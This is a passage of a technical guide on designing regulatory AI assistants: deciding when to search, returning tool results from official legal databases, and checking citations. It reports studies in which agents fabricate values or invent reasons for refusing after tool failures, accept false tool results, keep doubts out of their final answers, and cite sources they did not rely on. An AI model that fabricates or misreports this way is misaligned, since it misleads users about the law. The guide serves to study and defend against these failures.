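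Predicted need was also a poor guide in some tests. On factual questions based on real users' requests, the classifier ranked a question that needed a search above one that didn't in only 54% to 67% of pairs, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. On hard arithmetic problems, using the classifier raised Mistral Small's calculator use from 5% of problems to 43%, but the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The model needed help but couldn't use the calculator well. Classifiers trained to predict utility directly were even less reliable, because they also have to anticipate what the tool will return and what the model will do with it.

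### Training the decision into the model

A developer can train the model to make better decisions about when to look something up, instead of adding a controller. This again requires access to the weights or a vendor that offers such training.

#### Examples and preference pairs

In supervised training, the model imitates good examples. To create them, a developer runs each question without the tool. If the model answers correctly, that direct answer becomes the example, and if it answers wrongly, the example shows a tool call followed by an answer. Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2024) used a related idea, training a model to write special markers that show when it should fetch a passage and whether the passage supports its answer.

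Training a model to copy examples may improve its answers without teaching it when to search. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that training on 900 examples raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in three models but substantially reduced tool calls in only one of them. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before training.

Preference training on when to look something up pairs a response that makes a lookup with one that doesn't, and the preferred response should depend on the question. Zeng and colleagues always favoured the response with fewer calls, so their training could reduce needless calls but did not train the model to make needed calls it was skipping. For a regulatory assistant, the pairs should include questions about amended law, with the lookup as the preferred response.

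#### Reinforcement learning

Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for correct answers and lets it learn when to search through trial and error. Training this way can lead to excessive tool use, as with the mathematics models of Zeng and colleagues. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model searched on every test question, although it could have answered 28% of them from memory.

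Penalizing each search causes the opposite error, where the model answers from memory when it should search. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.05 for each search. It answered 33.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.1% for the Search-R1 version. When it answered from memory, it was wrong 64% of the time on average.

Lin and colleagues then trained the model to answer questions before training it to decide when to search. Their method first teaches the model to answer both from memory and with search. It then measures how often the model answers each question correctly from memory, and rewards it for correctly predicting whether that rate is at least half. Accuracy rose to 36.0%, and the error rate when the model chose memory fell to 55%. Searching wouldn't have fixed all of those errors, since even the model that always searched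 got most questions wrong.

A fixed penalty for each search also becomes less suitable as training proceeds. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that the share of questions a model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between two points in training. With a fixed penalty, searches fell sharply and training eventually collapsed.

Their solution is to run each training question both with and without search. If the model can answer alone, every search lowers the reward. If it succeeds only with search, only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer lower the reward. Unclear cases carry no penalty, and wrong answers never earn a bonus for avoiding searches. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.97 searches per question and got 48.7% right. An earlier method, *HiPRAG* (2025), got 49.8% right but averaged 2.19 searches. It uses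 language models as judges to check for both skipped and needless searches. *HiPRAG* reports that, in a manual check, the judges were correct on 95.6% of the skipped searches and 98.3% of the needless ones.

Other 2026 work directly rewards or penalises the decision whether to call a tool. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* combines rewards for this decision, the format of the call and the answer. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 80.8% on When2Call, a benchmark for deciding when to use tools, 11.5 points above the original model. Rewarding right answers alone evidently leaves much of this skill untrained, since the score fell to 72.5% without the reward for the decision but only to 79.0% without the reward for the answer.

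*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has GPT-5 Nano judge each call and subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the judge decides that a competent model wouldn't have needed the call. The penalty doesn't apply when the model skips a call it should have made. It could even discourage needed lookups if the judge's memory is out of date. For example, a judge that learned the AI Act's old dates might label a search for the current ones unnecessary. For legal questions, the judge should receive the current official text.

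### Choosing between selective and forced lookups

Whether to let the model decide when to look something up should depend mostly on the stakes. A designer should force lookups for filing deadlines and the dates when legal duties begin, even if a selective method performs well on average, because the available signals that a lookup is needed are weakest for law that has recently changed.

Selective lookup makes more sense for large numbers of low-risk questions, especially when searches are slow or often return irrelevant pages. For an assistant that gets a few hundred questions a day, avoiding some searches may not justify the work of measuring and updating a threshold.

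The choice of method depends on the designer's access to the model. With an open-weight model, a designer can train a probe or the model itself. With a commercial model available only through an API, the practical signals are agreement among repeated answers, stated confidence and, where the vendor provides them, token probabilities. Small open models may also need forced lookups the most, since several of them were often wrong when they chose to rely on memory.

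The two approaches can work together if the signal can add lookups but can't cancel any that the rules require. A question about a fine would always trigger a search, however confident the model was, while a question about a general concept would trigger one only if the model gave inconsistent answers.

The remaining answers from memory still need checking. If the assistant gives 600,000 of them a month, the software could look up a random 1% afterwards, which would cost $300 at five cents each. If 120 of those 6,000 answers contradicted the official source, the error rate would be 2%, or about 12,000 wrong answers a month. Sorting the errors by topic would show which kinds of question to add to the rules, and a sudden rise in errors on one topic could reveal an amendment that nobody had noticed.

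## Connecting an agent to an official source and keeping the answer faithful to it

The answer can be no better than the source the tool reaches, whether a rule or the model's own uncertainty prompts the lookup. A regulatory assistant could search the open web, search a set of documents chosen by its designer, or retrieve a provision by its number from an official database.

| | Open web search | Curated document store | Official database |
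|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | A search phrase | A search phrase | An identifier and a date |
| What it gets back | Pages by anyone, ranked by relevance | Passages from the chosen documents | The text of one provision |
| Who keeps it current | Each page's owner, if anyone | The designer | The publisher |
| Typical error | An outdated or unofficial copy | A file nobody replaced, or a missed passage | The wrong provision, or a missing amendment |

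An agent that searches the open web to answer the AI Act question may find the old dates, which appear in both DATUREX's copy of Article 113 and the Commission's own proposal. A curated store keeps out third-party copies, but one filled in June 2026 would return the same old dates until somebody replaced the file. A search of the store can also miss relevant passages, as E5 did in the tests by Das and colleagues.

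A database query avoids these problems if the agent knows which provision it needs. The compliance officer didn't mention Article 113, so the agent would have to find that number first. A sensible design uses search to identify the provision and takes the wording only from the database. This advice rests on how the three sources work, not on measured error rates.

### What two official databases offer

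#### US federal regulations

The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) contains the permanent rules of US federal agencies. The eCFR is a web version that the Office of the Federal Register updates daily. Each rule has a fixed address. For example, "2 CFR 1532.137" means section 1532.137 in Title 2, one of the Code's broad subject divisions.

According to the *eCFR SDK*, an unofficial software kit for the database, software can request a title, a part or a single section as it stood on a given date. It can also request a list of corrections and a list of a title's sections with the date each was last amended.

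eCFR's *Developer Resources* lists three dates that the database returns for each title: the latest amendment, the latest issue and the day to which the text is up to date. An agent that confuses them could reject a current text as outdated. For example, in one copy of Title 1, shown with eCFR's *Effective Date Statement*, the last amendment was on 29 December 2022, but the text was up to date as of 6 August 2026.

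The Office of the Federal Register usually enters an amendment within two business days of its effective date. But its guide to how it updates the eCFR describes several cases in which the text can mislead:

- If parts of an amendment take effect at different times, the current text may already include the later part. A note at the end of the section gives the later date.
- Temporary rules, which last less than a year, don't appear at all.
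- A court decision can change a rule retroactively, and the Office adds a notice only in some cases.
- An agency can change the date by which people must comply without changing the text of the rule. The database doesn't link to such notices.

The last gap is the most serious for an assistant that answers questions about deadlines, because an exact lookup could return the right rule with the wrong compliance date. The guide advises researchers to verify effective dates in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Instructions printed in the Code of Federal Regulations also tell readers to use the two publications together.

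An agent can do this second check itself because the Federal Register's REST API requires no key. However, the API splits long lists of results into pages and stops at 2,000. The tool has to fetch every page, or narrow the search by date, before it can report that no later notice exists.

#### UK legislation

The National Archives' *Legislation API* gives software access to the UK statute book on legislation.gov.uk, at different levels of detail and for different dates. Adding "/data.xml" to the address of a piece of legislation returns its text in a structured format, according to the site's *data reuse documentation*.

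The main difficulty is that the text may lag behind the law. *Limitations*, a page about the API, warns that the text doesn't include every recent amendment. It tells developers to check the metadata, the descriptive information supplied with the text, for known changes that editors haven't yet applied. The page is undated, so there may be fewer of these changes now, but a tool should check the metadata as long as any remain.

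If software requests a single section, the metadata lists only the unapplied changes that affect that section or the whole piece of legislation, according to the *data reuse documentation*. The list is therefore specific enough to give to the model. Some sections have different versions for different parts of the UK, and the main text then contains only one version, with a pointer to the other. A tool that ignored the pointer could give a tenant in Scotland the wording for England.

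In both databases, important warnings appear in end notes or metadata, outside the operative wording. A designer who keeps only the operative wording, perhaps to shorten the model's input, removes the evidence that the wording may be out of date.

### What the tool should return

The tool should give the model enough information to tell which law it has, for which place and date, and whether anything is missing. For the AI Act question, a good return might look like this:

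```
{
  "status": "ok",
  "complete": true,
  "identifier": "Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, Article 113",
  "jurisdiction": "European Union",
  "text": "(the full article)",
  "this_version_in_force_from": "2026-07-27",
  "this_version_in_force_to": null,
  "last_amended_by": "Regulation (EU) 2026/1744",
  "unapplied_changes": [],
  "notes": [],
  "source_up_to_date_as_of": "2026-10-06",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-10-07T09:14:05Z"
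}
```

The field names are deliberately long to prevent misreading. A field called "in_force_from" could lead the model to write that the high-risk duties began on 27 July 2026, when that is only the day the new version of Article 113 took effect. The dates for the duties are in the article's text.

The tool also needs to report the retrieval time separately from the date to which the source is current. A query made this morning can return text last updated in June, so a recent retrieval time doesn't by itself show that the text is up to date.

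The status field should distinguish an answer of "nothing there" from no answer at all:

| Status | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| ok | The database returned the provision | Read the text and the notes |
| not_found | The database responded but has no such provision for that date | Check the identifier and date, then try once more |
| repealed | The provision existed but is no longer in force | Report the repeal and its date |
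| incomplete | Part of the text or list is missing | Fetch the rest before answering |
| failed | The database gave no usable response | Wait and retry, then tell the user |

If a tool returned an empty result for both "not_found" and "failed", the model might tell a firm that no rule exists when the server was down. The eCFR's interface already makes much of this distinction, so the tool only needs to pass it on. API Evangelist's *eCFR Versioner Service API*, an independent profile, lists code 404, the web's standard code for "not found", among the responses to a request for text. For version lists, code 400 means that the database couldn't process the request, and code 503 means that the title is temporarily unavailable and includes a suggested wait in seconds.

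Vaquill's commercial interface distinguishes an empty change history from a failed lookup. *Get this section's change history* treats an empty history as a valid answer if the section exists. *Point in time* describes a flag for past versions that the company has reconstructed without having observed every change, and warns developers not to present such a text as authoritative. An agent asked what the law was in 2023 needs that warning along with the text.

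### When memory and the result disagree

Even when a tool returns the correct date, the model may not repeat it faithfully, because it writes from its weights as well as its input, and the returned date is only one part of that input. If the training text repeated the old date many times, the model may write that date instead, much as some models in Soni's tests ignored the values their tools returned.

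The evidence on why this happens is mostly indirect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models false results and measured how often the models used them. The models used false search results less often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. They also repeated false summaries of scientific papers less often when the papers were published before the models' training cut-offs. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to use a false result when they know the material.

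That resistance is useful when the model's memory is right, but it could also lead the model to reject a correct result when its memory is out of date. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the memory or the result is wrong. If a model was trained on the AI Act's old dates, both the new dates and mistaken ones returned by a tool would conflict with its memory.

Plausibility also affects whether models accept an answer. In the web-search test, the models adopted false answers 68.0% of the time when these were real and easily confused with the right one, but only 12.6% of the time when they were unrelated to the question. The AI Act's new date is a plausible alternative to the old one, so most models would probably accept it if a tool returned it clearly. They might be less likely to accept an unexpected legal change, such as a 90% drop in a fee.

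### How often agents trust a wrong result

The same experiments show that excessive trust in tools is common. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that did calculations. For the search test, another model rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions to include a chosen false answer. For example, the results of a search for the German chancellor might name Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office.

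The adoption rate is how often a model gave the false answer after a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same measure for questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool and type of error | Average adoption rate | Average override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, plausible false answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search, invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
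| Web search, unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Document summary, one main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculation, error factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For plausible search errors, the adoption rate ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. On 90 of the questions, the larger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49% and 59% of the false answers they received. They adopted false answers on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own. These figures for the larger models are rough because each question was run only once.

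The 68.0% partly reflects a reasonable policy. The editing removed the correct answer from the results, leaving the agent with several pages that all agreed. For a question about who holds an office today, following those pages over a memory that may be a year old is often right. The override rate is better evidence of harm, but an agent can't determine in advance which of its memories are correct. Models also accepted unrelated values, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, which is harder to defend.

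The calculator results are also harder to excuse, because arithmetic doesn't change after training. The models solved 85.3% of the problems without the tool, but when they used it, they gave wrong answers to a third of the problems they could solve on their own.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found that tool access can lower scores even without planted errors. Giving Qwen3-8B direct access to tools raised its score on a test of multi-step tasks from 4.8% to 15.2% but lowered its score on difficult science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%. They attribute the drop to retrieved material displacing correct memories. This explanation would fit the results of Yang and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

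#### Doubts that don't reach the user

Users rarely learn about these conflicts. Only 4.2% of answers that contained a false search result or calculation warned the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer. Excluding that model, the figure was 1.5%.

Yet some models had noticed the problem. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and it contained the right number in 73% and 64%. The final answer still gave the wrong one. A designer who reads the reasoning in a log may therefore find doubts that the user never saw. (Other developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so comparisons between models are unreliable.)

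How the information reached the model also affected how often the model adopted it. In six models, adoption of a false calculation fell from 40.2% to 3.8% when the prompt presented the output as background information instead of a tool result. For search results, the same change raised adoption from 75.4% to 82.7%. The conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool, so presentation may not be the whole cause. But the search figures suggest that retrieving results before the model writes won't make it less likely to adopt false ones.

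#### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues then tried adding three instructions to the prompt on six of the models. The instructions were to weigh the result against the model's own knowledge ("compare"), to check conflicting results with more tool calls ("verify"), and to report conflicts ("disclose").

| Prompt | Search: accuracy with correct results | Search: false answers adopted | Calculator: accuracy with correct results | Calculator: false answers adopted |
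|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 94.2% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 99.9% | 38.6% |

"Compare" reduced the adoption of false search results the most, but it also made models reject some correct ones. Models would probably reject more correct results about recently amended law, where their own knowledge is most likely to be wrong. "Verify" did not change accuracy, so it is the safer choice, though models still adopted 70% of the false search results.

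The test probably understates what verification can do, because any further search also returned doctored results and so couldn't expose the error. An agent that can consult a separate official source has a better chance of catching it.

Labels on the search results had little effect. The researchers told the models to consider the labels, then marked each false result with a source or a reliability rating. Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3% with the rating "Low" and to 74.9% with "High". It was 72.4% with the source label "Wikipedia" and 71.1% with "X", the social network. A designer therefore shouldn't expect a model to rank sources correctly just because the tool returns their names, and should have the software rank them instead.

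Training helped no more than labels did. Across four methods and three larger open models, the largest drop in adoption of false results was 4.7 percentage points, and it came with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy when the results were correct. Methods that only showed the models good examples made them less accurate with correct results and did not reliably make them more resistant to false ones.

### When the lookup fails

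When a tool returns no usable value, an honest agent would report this, but the model might guess instead. Two studies tested which of these happens, and both found that it depends heavily on how the tool fails.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 questions about fictional internal records, such as a bank balance or a stock level. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that its tools were meant to be able to answer.

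The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, compared with 10.17% without that instruction.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout, marked as an error | 0.0% |
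| A cut-off result | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired information | 18.6% |
| Unreadable text | 23.3% |
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |

All the failures below the top row came with the status "ok". The model reported every failure that the tool had marked as an error, but it often missed those it had to detect itself.

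The highest rate, 45.3%, includes responses that repeated the unusable text as the answer. "The balance is [REDACTED]" would count as fabrication just like an invented sum, though a user could easily spot it. Sethi and colleagues don't separate the two, so the share of responses with invented values may be much lower. For a legal tool, the 18.6% rate for outdated information is more worrying, because an expired date looks exactly like a valid one.

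#### A required status line

The researchers examined prompts from nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. The most effective remedy was an instruction to begin the answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", along with a list of results that count as failures. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. Responses changed from dishonest to honest on 92 questions and in the opposite direction on one.

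When the model was told to check the result but had no failure status to report, 6.54% of its responses were still dishonest. The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The status line also reduced dishonest responses with the prompts of three existing frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompts, the share of dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

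Software can read the line and block any answer marked "FAILED". It should also block answers without the line, since nearly half of them contained a fabrication.

However, the benchmark contained no successful lookups. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly, so the results can't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result. A designer should measure that before adopting the instruction. The study also relied mainly on one older model. The judge that labelled the responses came from the same model family, and humans checked only 30 of them.

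#### Partial data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They made a tool fail in one of nine ways, but each task had another way to find the answer. They counted a run as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
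|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents' fabrication rates ranged from 6% to 26%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so comparing only their accuracy would miss the main difference between them.

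Partial data caused the most fabrication, at 38.3% of runs. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a table without any error. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3% may be too low, because in over a quarter of the runs with this fault, the fault didn't change the returned data.

This seems to contradict Sethi and colleagues, who found that cut-off results caused little dishonesty. But the results in their tests stopped before the requested value, so the model could see that it was missing. An agent that receives half a table can still calculate a total, and may not notice that rows are missing. Similarly, an agent might receive a legal article without the last paragraph, which contains the exception, or only the first page of a long list of amendments. It could then write a fluent answer that matches everything it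 received but omits the exception or the remaining amendments.

In these longer tasks, agents sometimes fabricated answers even when the error was clear. When the agent lacked permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest report of failure. Perhaps the agents had more chances to go wrong because they could look elsewhere for the answer. Two of them were also small or old models.

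Kaynar and colleagues varied the returned content but kept the task and the point of failure the same. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Agents also gave more correct answers with the unavailability message than with partial data (60.5% against 42.0%), presumably because they looked for another source.

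This supports designing tools to report incomplete results as incomplete instead of passing them on as successes. The software can compare the number of rows received with the total, check that the text contains the expected article number and all its paragraphs, and reject placeholders. Sethi and colleagues also suggest flagging failures that would otherwise be hidden, but they didn't test this.

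#### Checks after the answer

In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, instructing agents never to invent data reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing has no reason to think it is inventing any.

The researchers also built a monitor that combined a stronger language model with checks written in code. The code looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculated totals. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrication fell to 10.8%. The monitor added an average of more than six model calls per run.

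With partial data, though, fabrication fell only to 32.1%. The monitor's model was triggered only by a visible error, and the code check passed because the answer matched the rows the agent had received. The gate described earlier, which checks whether each date in an answer appears in the retrieved text, has the same limitation. Neither can detect a missing paragraph, so the tool has to check that the result is complete before passing it to the model.

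Reasoning also helped. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A designer who turns off reasoning to save time should at least leave it on when the model reads the law.

### A rule of precedence

A designer needs a fixed rule for which source prevails, since models can't be relied on to choose. The starting point is how often each source is wrong. Let m be the chance that memory is wrong on a certain kind of question, and t the chance that the tool's result is wrong. If the errors are independent and we leave out the cases in which both are wrong, the odds that the result is right when the two disagree are:

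m(1 − t) to t(1 − m)

With invented error rates, this gives:

| Question and source | Memory wrong | Result wrong | Odds that the result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline, official database | 20% | 1% | About 25 to 1 |
| Filing deadline, open web search | 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 |
| Date the AI Act entered into force, open web search | 0.5% | 3% | About 1 to 6 |

A retrieved result deserves more trust than the agent's memory only if its source is wrong less often. An official database should easily be more reliable than memory for law that can change. An ordinary web page may not be, and for a stable, well-known date it can be less reliable than memory.

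A model's memory and a web page are not always independent. If the model remembers the AI Act's old dates and the search returns a page with the same dates, nothing signals a conflict. The dates in the tool's output are therefore needed to show whether an answer is current, because a web page that agrees with the model's memory may be just as outdated.

For a regulatory assistant, a reasonable order of precedence is:

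1. the official publication of the law, including any later act that amends it
2. the official database's text for the relevant place and date
3. guidance from the responsible authority, such as the Commission's timeline
4. other websites and commercial copies
5. the model's memory.

Memory has the lowest priority, but it can still prompt a check when it disagrees with the source. The most useful check is whether an amendment explains the difference. Suppose the model's training ended before July 2026 and its memory gives 2 August 2026, while the tool returns 2 December 2027 and lists an amending regulation from July 2026. The amendment accounts for the difference, so the agent can answer. If the tool listed no amendment since 2024, the agent should look for an explanation for the new date.

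| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The official text is complete and current, and any conflict with memory has an explanation | Answer from the text |
| The result conflicts with memory and no amendment explains it | Check a different official source |
| The database lists an unapplied change, or the law changed within the last few days | Read the amending act |
| The question is about a US compliance deadline | Check the Federal Register for later notices |
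| Only an unofficial page gives the answer | Look for the official text, and label the answer as unconfirmed if there is none |
| Two official sources disagree and neither replaces the other | Report both, with their dates, and refer the user to a person |
| The lookup failed, the text is incomplete, or a corrected identifier still finds nothing | Abstain and explain which of these happened |

The second check has to use a different source, because repeating the same query may return the same error. If the odds are 25 to 1 that the database is right, about one in 26 conflicts with it reveals a bad result. At five cents a check, finding each bad result costs about $1.30, compared with $5,000 for a missed deadline in the earlier example.

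To find such conflicts, the software could put the question to the model in a separate conversation, without the result, and compare the model's answer with the result. This avoids telling the model to be sceptical in general, which made models reject correct search results in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The check adds a model call each time, so it is best kept for questions where an error would have serious consequences.

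Most of the other conditions depend on fields that the tool returns, so ordinary code can apply them before the model writes. The code can withhold an incomplete text, fetch the amending act when the list of unapplied changes isn't empty, and stop when the status is "failed". When the agent abstains, it should tell the user what went wrong. A user told that "the official database did not respond" can try again in an hour, while one told that "the database has no Article 131 in this regulation" can check whether the number is right.

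## Citing sources and checking the citations

A citation is useful if it leads the reader to a text that settles the question. Four questions determine whether it does:

- Does the cited source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Is it in force, and does it apply to the user's situation?
- Did the model rely on it when writing the claim?

Suppose an agent tells the compliance officer on 7 October 2026, "Your duties begin on 2 December 2027." Every citation in this table passes the first test because it leads to a real text, but each fails a different one of the other tests.

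| The agent cites | The situation | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Article 113 of the AI Act as printed in 2024 | Annex III covers the firm's system | Support: the printed date is 2 August 2026 |
| Article 113 as amended in July 2026 | The system is part of a regulated product | Applicability: the date for those products is 2 August 2028 |
| Article 113 as amended in July 2026 | Annex III covers the system, but the model took the date from a news page and added the article afterwards | Reliance |

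An outdated text can also fully support a claim. If the agent had written "2 August 2026" and cited the 2024 text, the citation's only fault would be that the text is no longer in force.

A failure of reliance can cause errors when the source changes, even if the citation currently leads readers to the right date. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes such citations as post-rationalized: the model already has an answer and picks a document that agrees with it. After the next amendment to Article 113, an agent that cites the article without reading it may keep giving the old date.

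### How agents produce citations

The simplest method is to let the model write citations as ordinary text, but then nothing stops it from inventing one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) examines over 8,000 case citations in legal documents that eight generations of ChatGPT models drafted from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models referred to nonexistent cases or paired a real citation number with the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document.

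In the second method, the software numbers the retrieved documents and the model marks each sentence with one of the numbers. The software can reject a number that matches no document, so the cited source always exists, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

A third method ties each citation to an exact passage. With Anthropic's citations feature, the developer supplies the documents and the model writes its citations in a fixed format. Anthropic's software then converts them into the quoted text and its position in the document. For the AI Act answer, the result might look like this, with invented positions:

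```
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "2 December 2027",
  "citations": [{
    "type": "char_location",
    "cited_text": "(the words of Article 113 that give the date)",
    "document_index": 0,
    "document_title": "AI Act, Article 113, version of 27 July 2026",
    "start_char_index": 412,
    "end_char_index": 640
  }]
}
```

According to Anthropic, these citations can point only to a document or location that the developer supplied. But a claim may have no citation. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every extracted value will have one, so it tells developers to check for this in the Chinese edition of its documentation.

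When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, it promised references to the exact passages that Claude "uses" to generate its answers. The mechanism guarantees only that the quoted passage is in the document, not that the passage supports the claim or that the answer would have been different without it.

The last method adds citations to a finished answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with a set of reference texts and returns citations for the claims they support. The service also gives a support score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of claims that are supported. A claim that the texts support only in part counts as unsupported. Developers can raise a threshold to get fewer but stronger citations. Google Cloud recommends splitting long texts into smaller pieces before the check.

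Adding citations after the answer is written includes a check that each source supports its claim, but it can't show where the model got the claim, because the answer was already complete. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool added its citations this way. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 comparison between citing during writing and citing afterwards, which found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

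### How often cited pages support the claims

Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models search the web and write reports with links to their sources. Software matched each sentence to its links and opened the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was about the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the facts. The table shows six of the models.

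| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked and nearly all led to relevant pages, yet the pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

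When the researchers let the models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop in support to information overload.

The scoring probably exaggerates the problem, though. The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could fail against both. Agents that read more pages probably combine more of them, which might explain part of the drop. A link at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a claim failed if the judge was uncertain. The study lists 130 research questions, but the models' success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model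 was scored on only 30.

Other measurements are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another set, DRACO, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 98,020 claims that found insufficient support for about 11%.

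The share of unsupported claims therefore ranges from 6% to 83%, depending on the agent, how much it searches and how the claims are scored. These figures can't replace a test of one's own agent, but even 6% would be too high for an assistant that gives legal deadlines without a further check.

### Testing whether the model relied on the source

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to the wrong passage. They gave a model five passages and had it end every sentence of its answer with one citation. Then they copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. The passage that supported the sentence stayed in place, so a model that cited by meaning should still have cited it.

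In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The model changed its citation in 145 of 1,123 cases (12.9%) on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, it repeated its original citation, so the words caused the change.

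Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These agents did no better overall. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so training may still have had a small effect.

The planted words make the wrong passage appear to support the answer a little, so even a careful reader might hesitate. A model may also keep its original citation even though it answered from memory. The 12.9% therefore measures how strongly matching words attract citations in a small model, not the share of cited passages that the model never relied on.

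A designer can test reliance more directly by changing the source. The designer could replace 2 December 2027 with 2 December 2029 in a test copy of Article 113, make sure no other supplied document contains the real date, and ask the question again. If the agent still answers 2027 and cites the article, it isn't relying on the article for the date. The changed date works like the invented values in Soni's benchmark. This test belongs before release, since a reader can't detect reliance from a single finished answer.

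### Agents that check legal citations

To test automated checkers, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US appeals courts before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of court rulings from Dahl and colleagues' research, after checking each one by hand. They used 390 of the 1,300 items for the test.

Their agent first lists the citations, quotations and statements about rulings in the excerpt, then marks each one as correct, wrong or undecided as it works. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, or search CourtListener or the web by keyword. It can open an opinion it finds, search within it and read selected lines. It can also take notes and reason, and it has up to 30 steps per excerpt.

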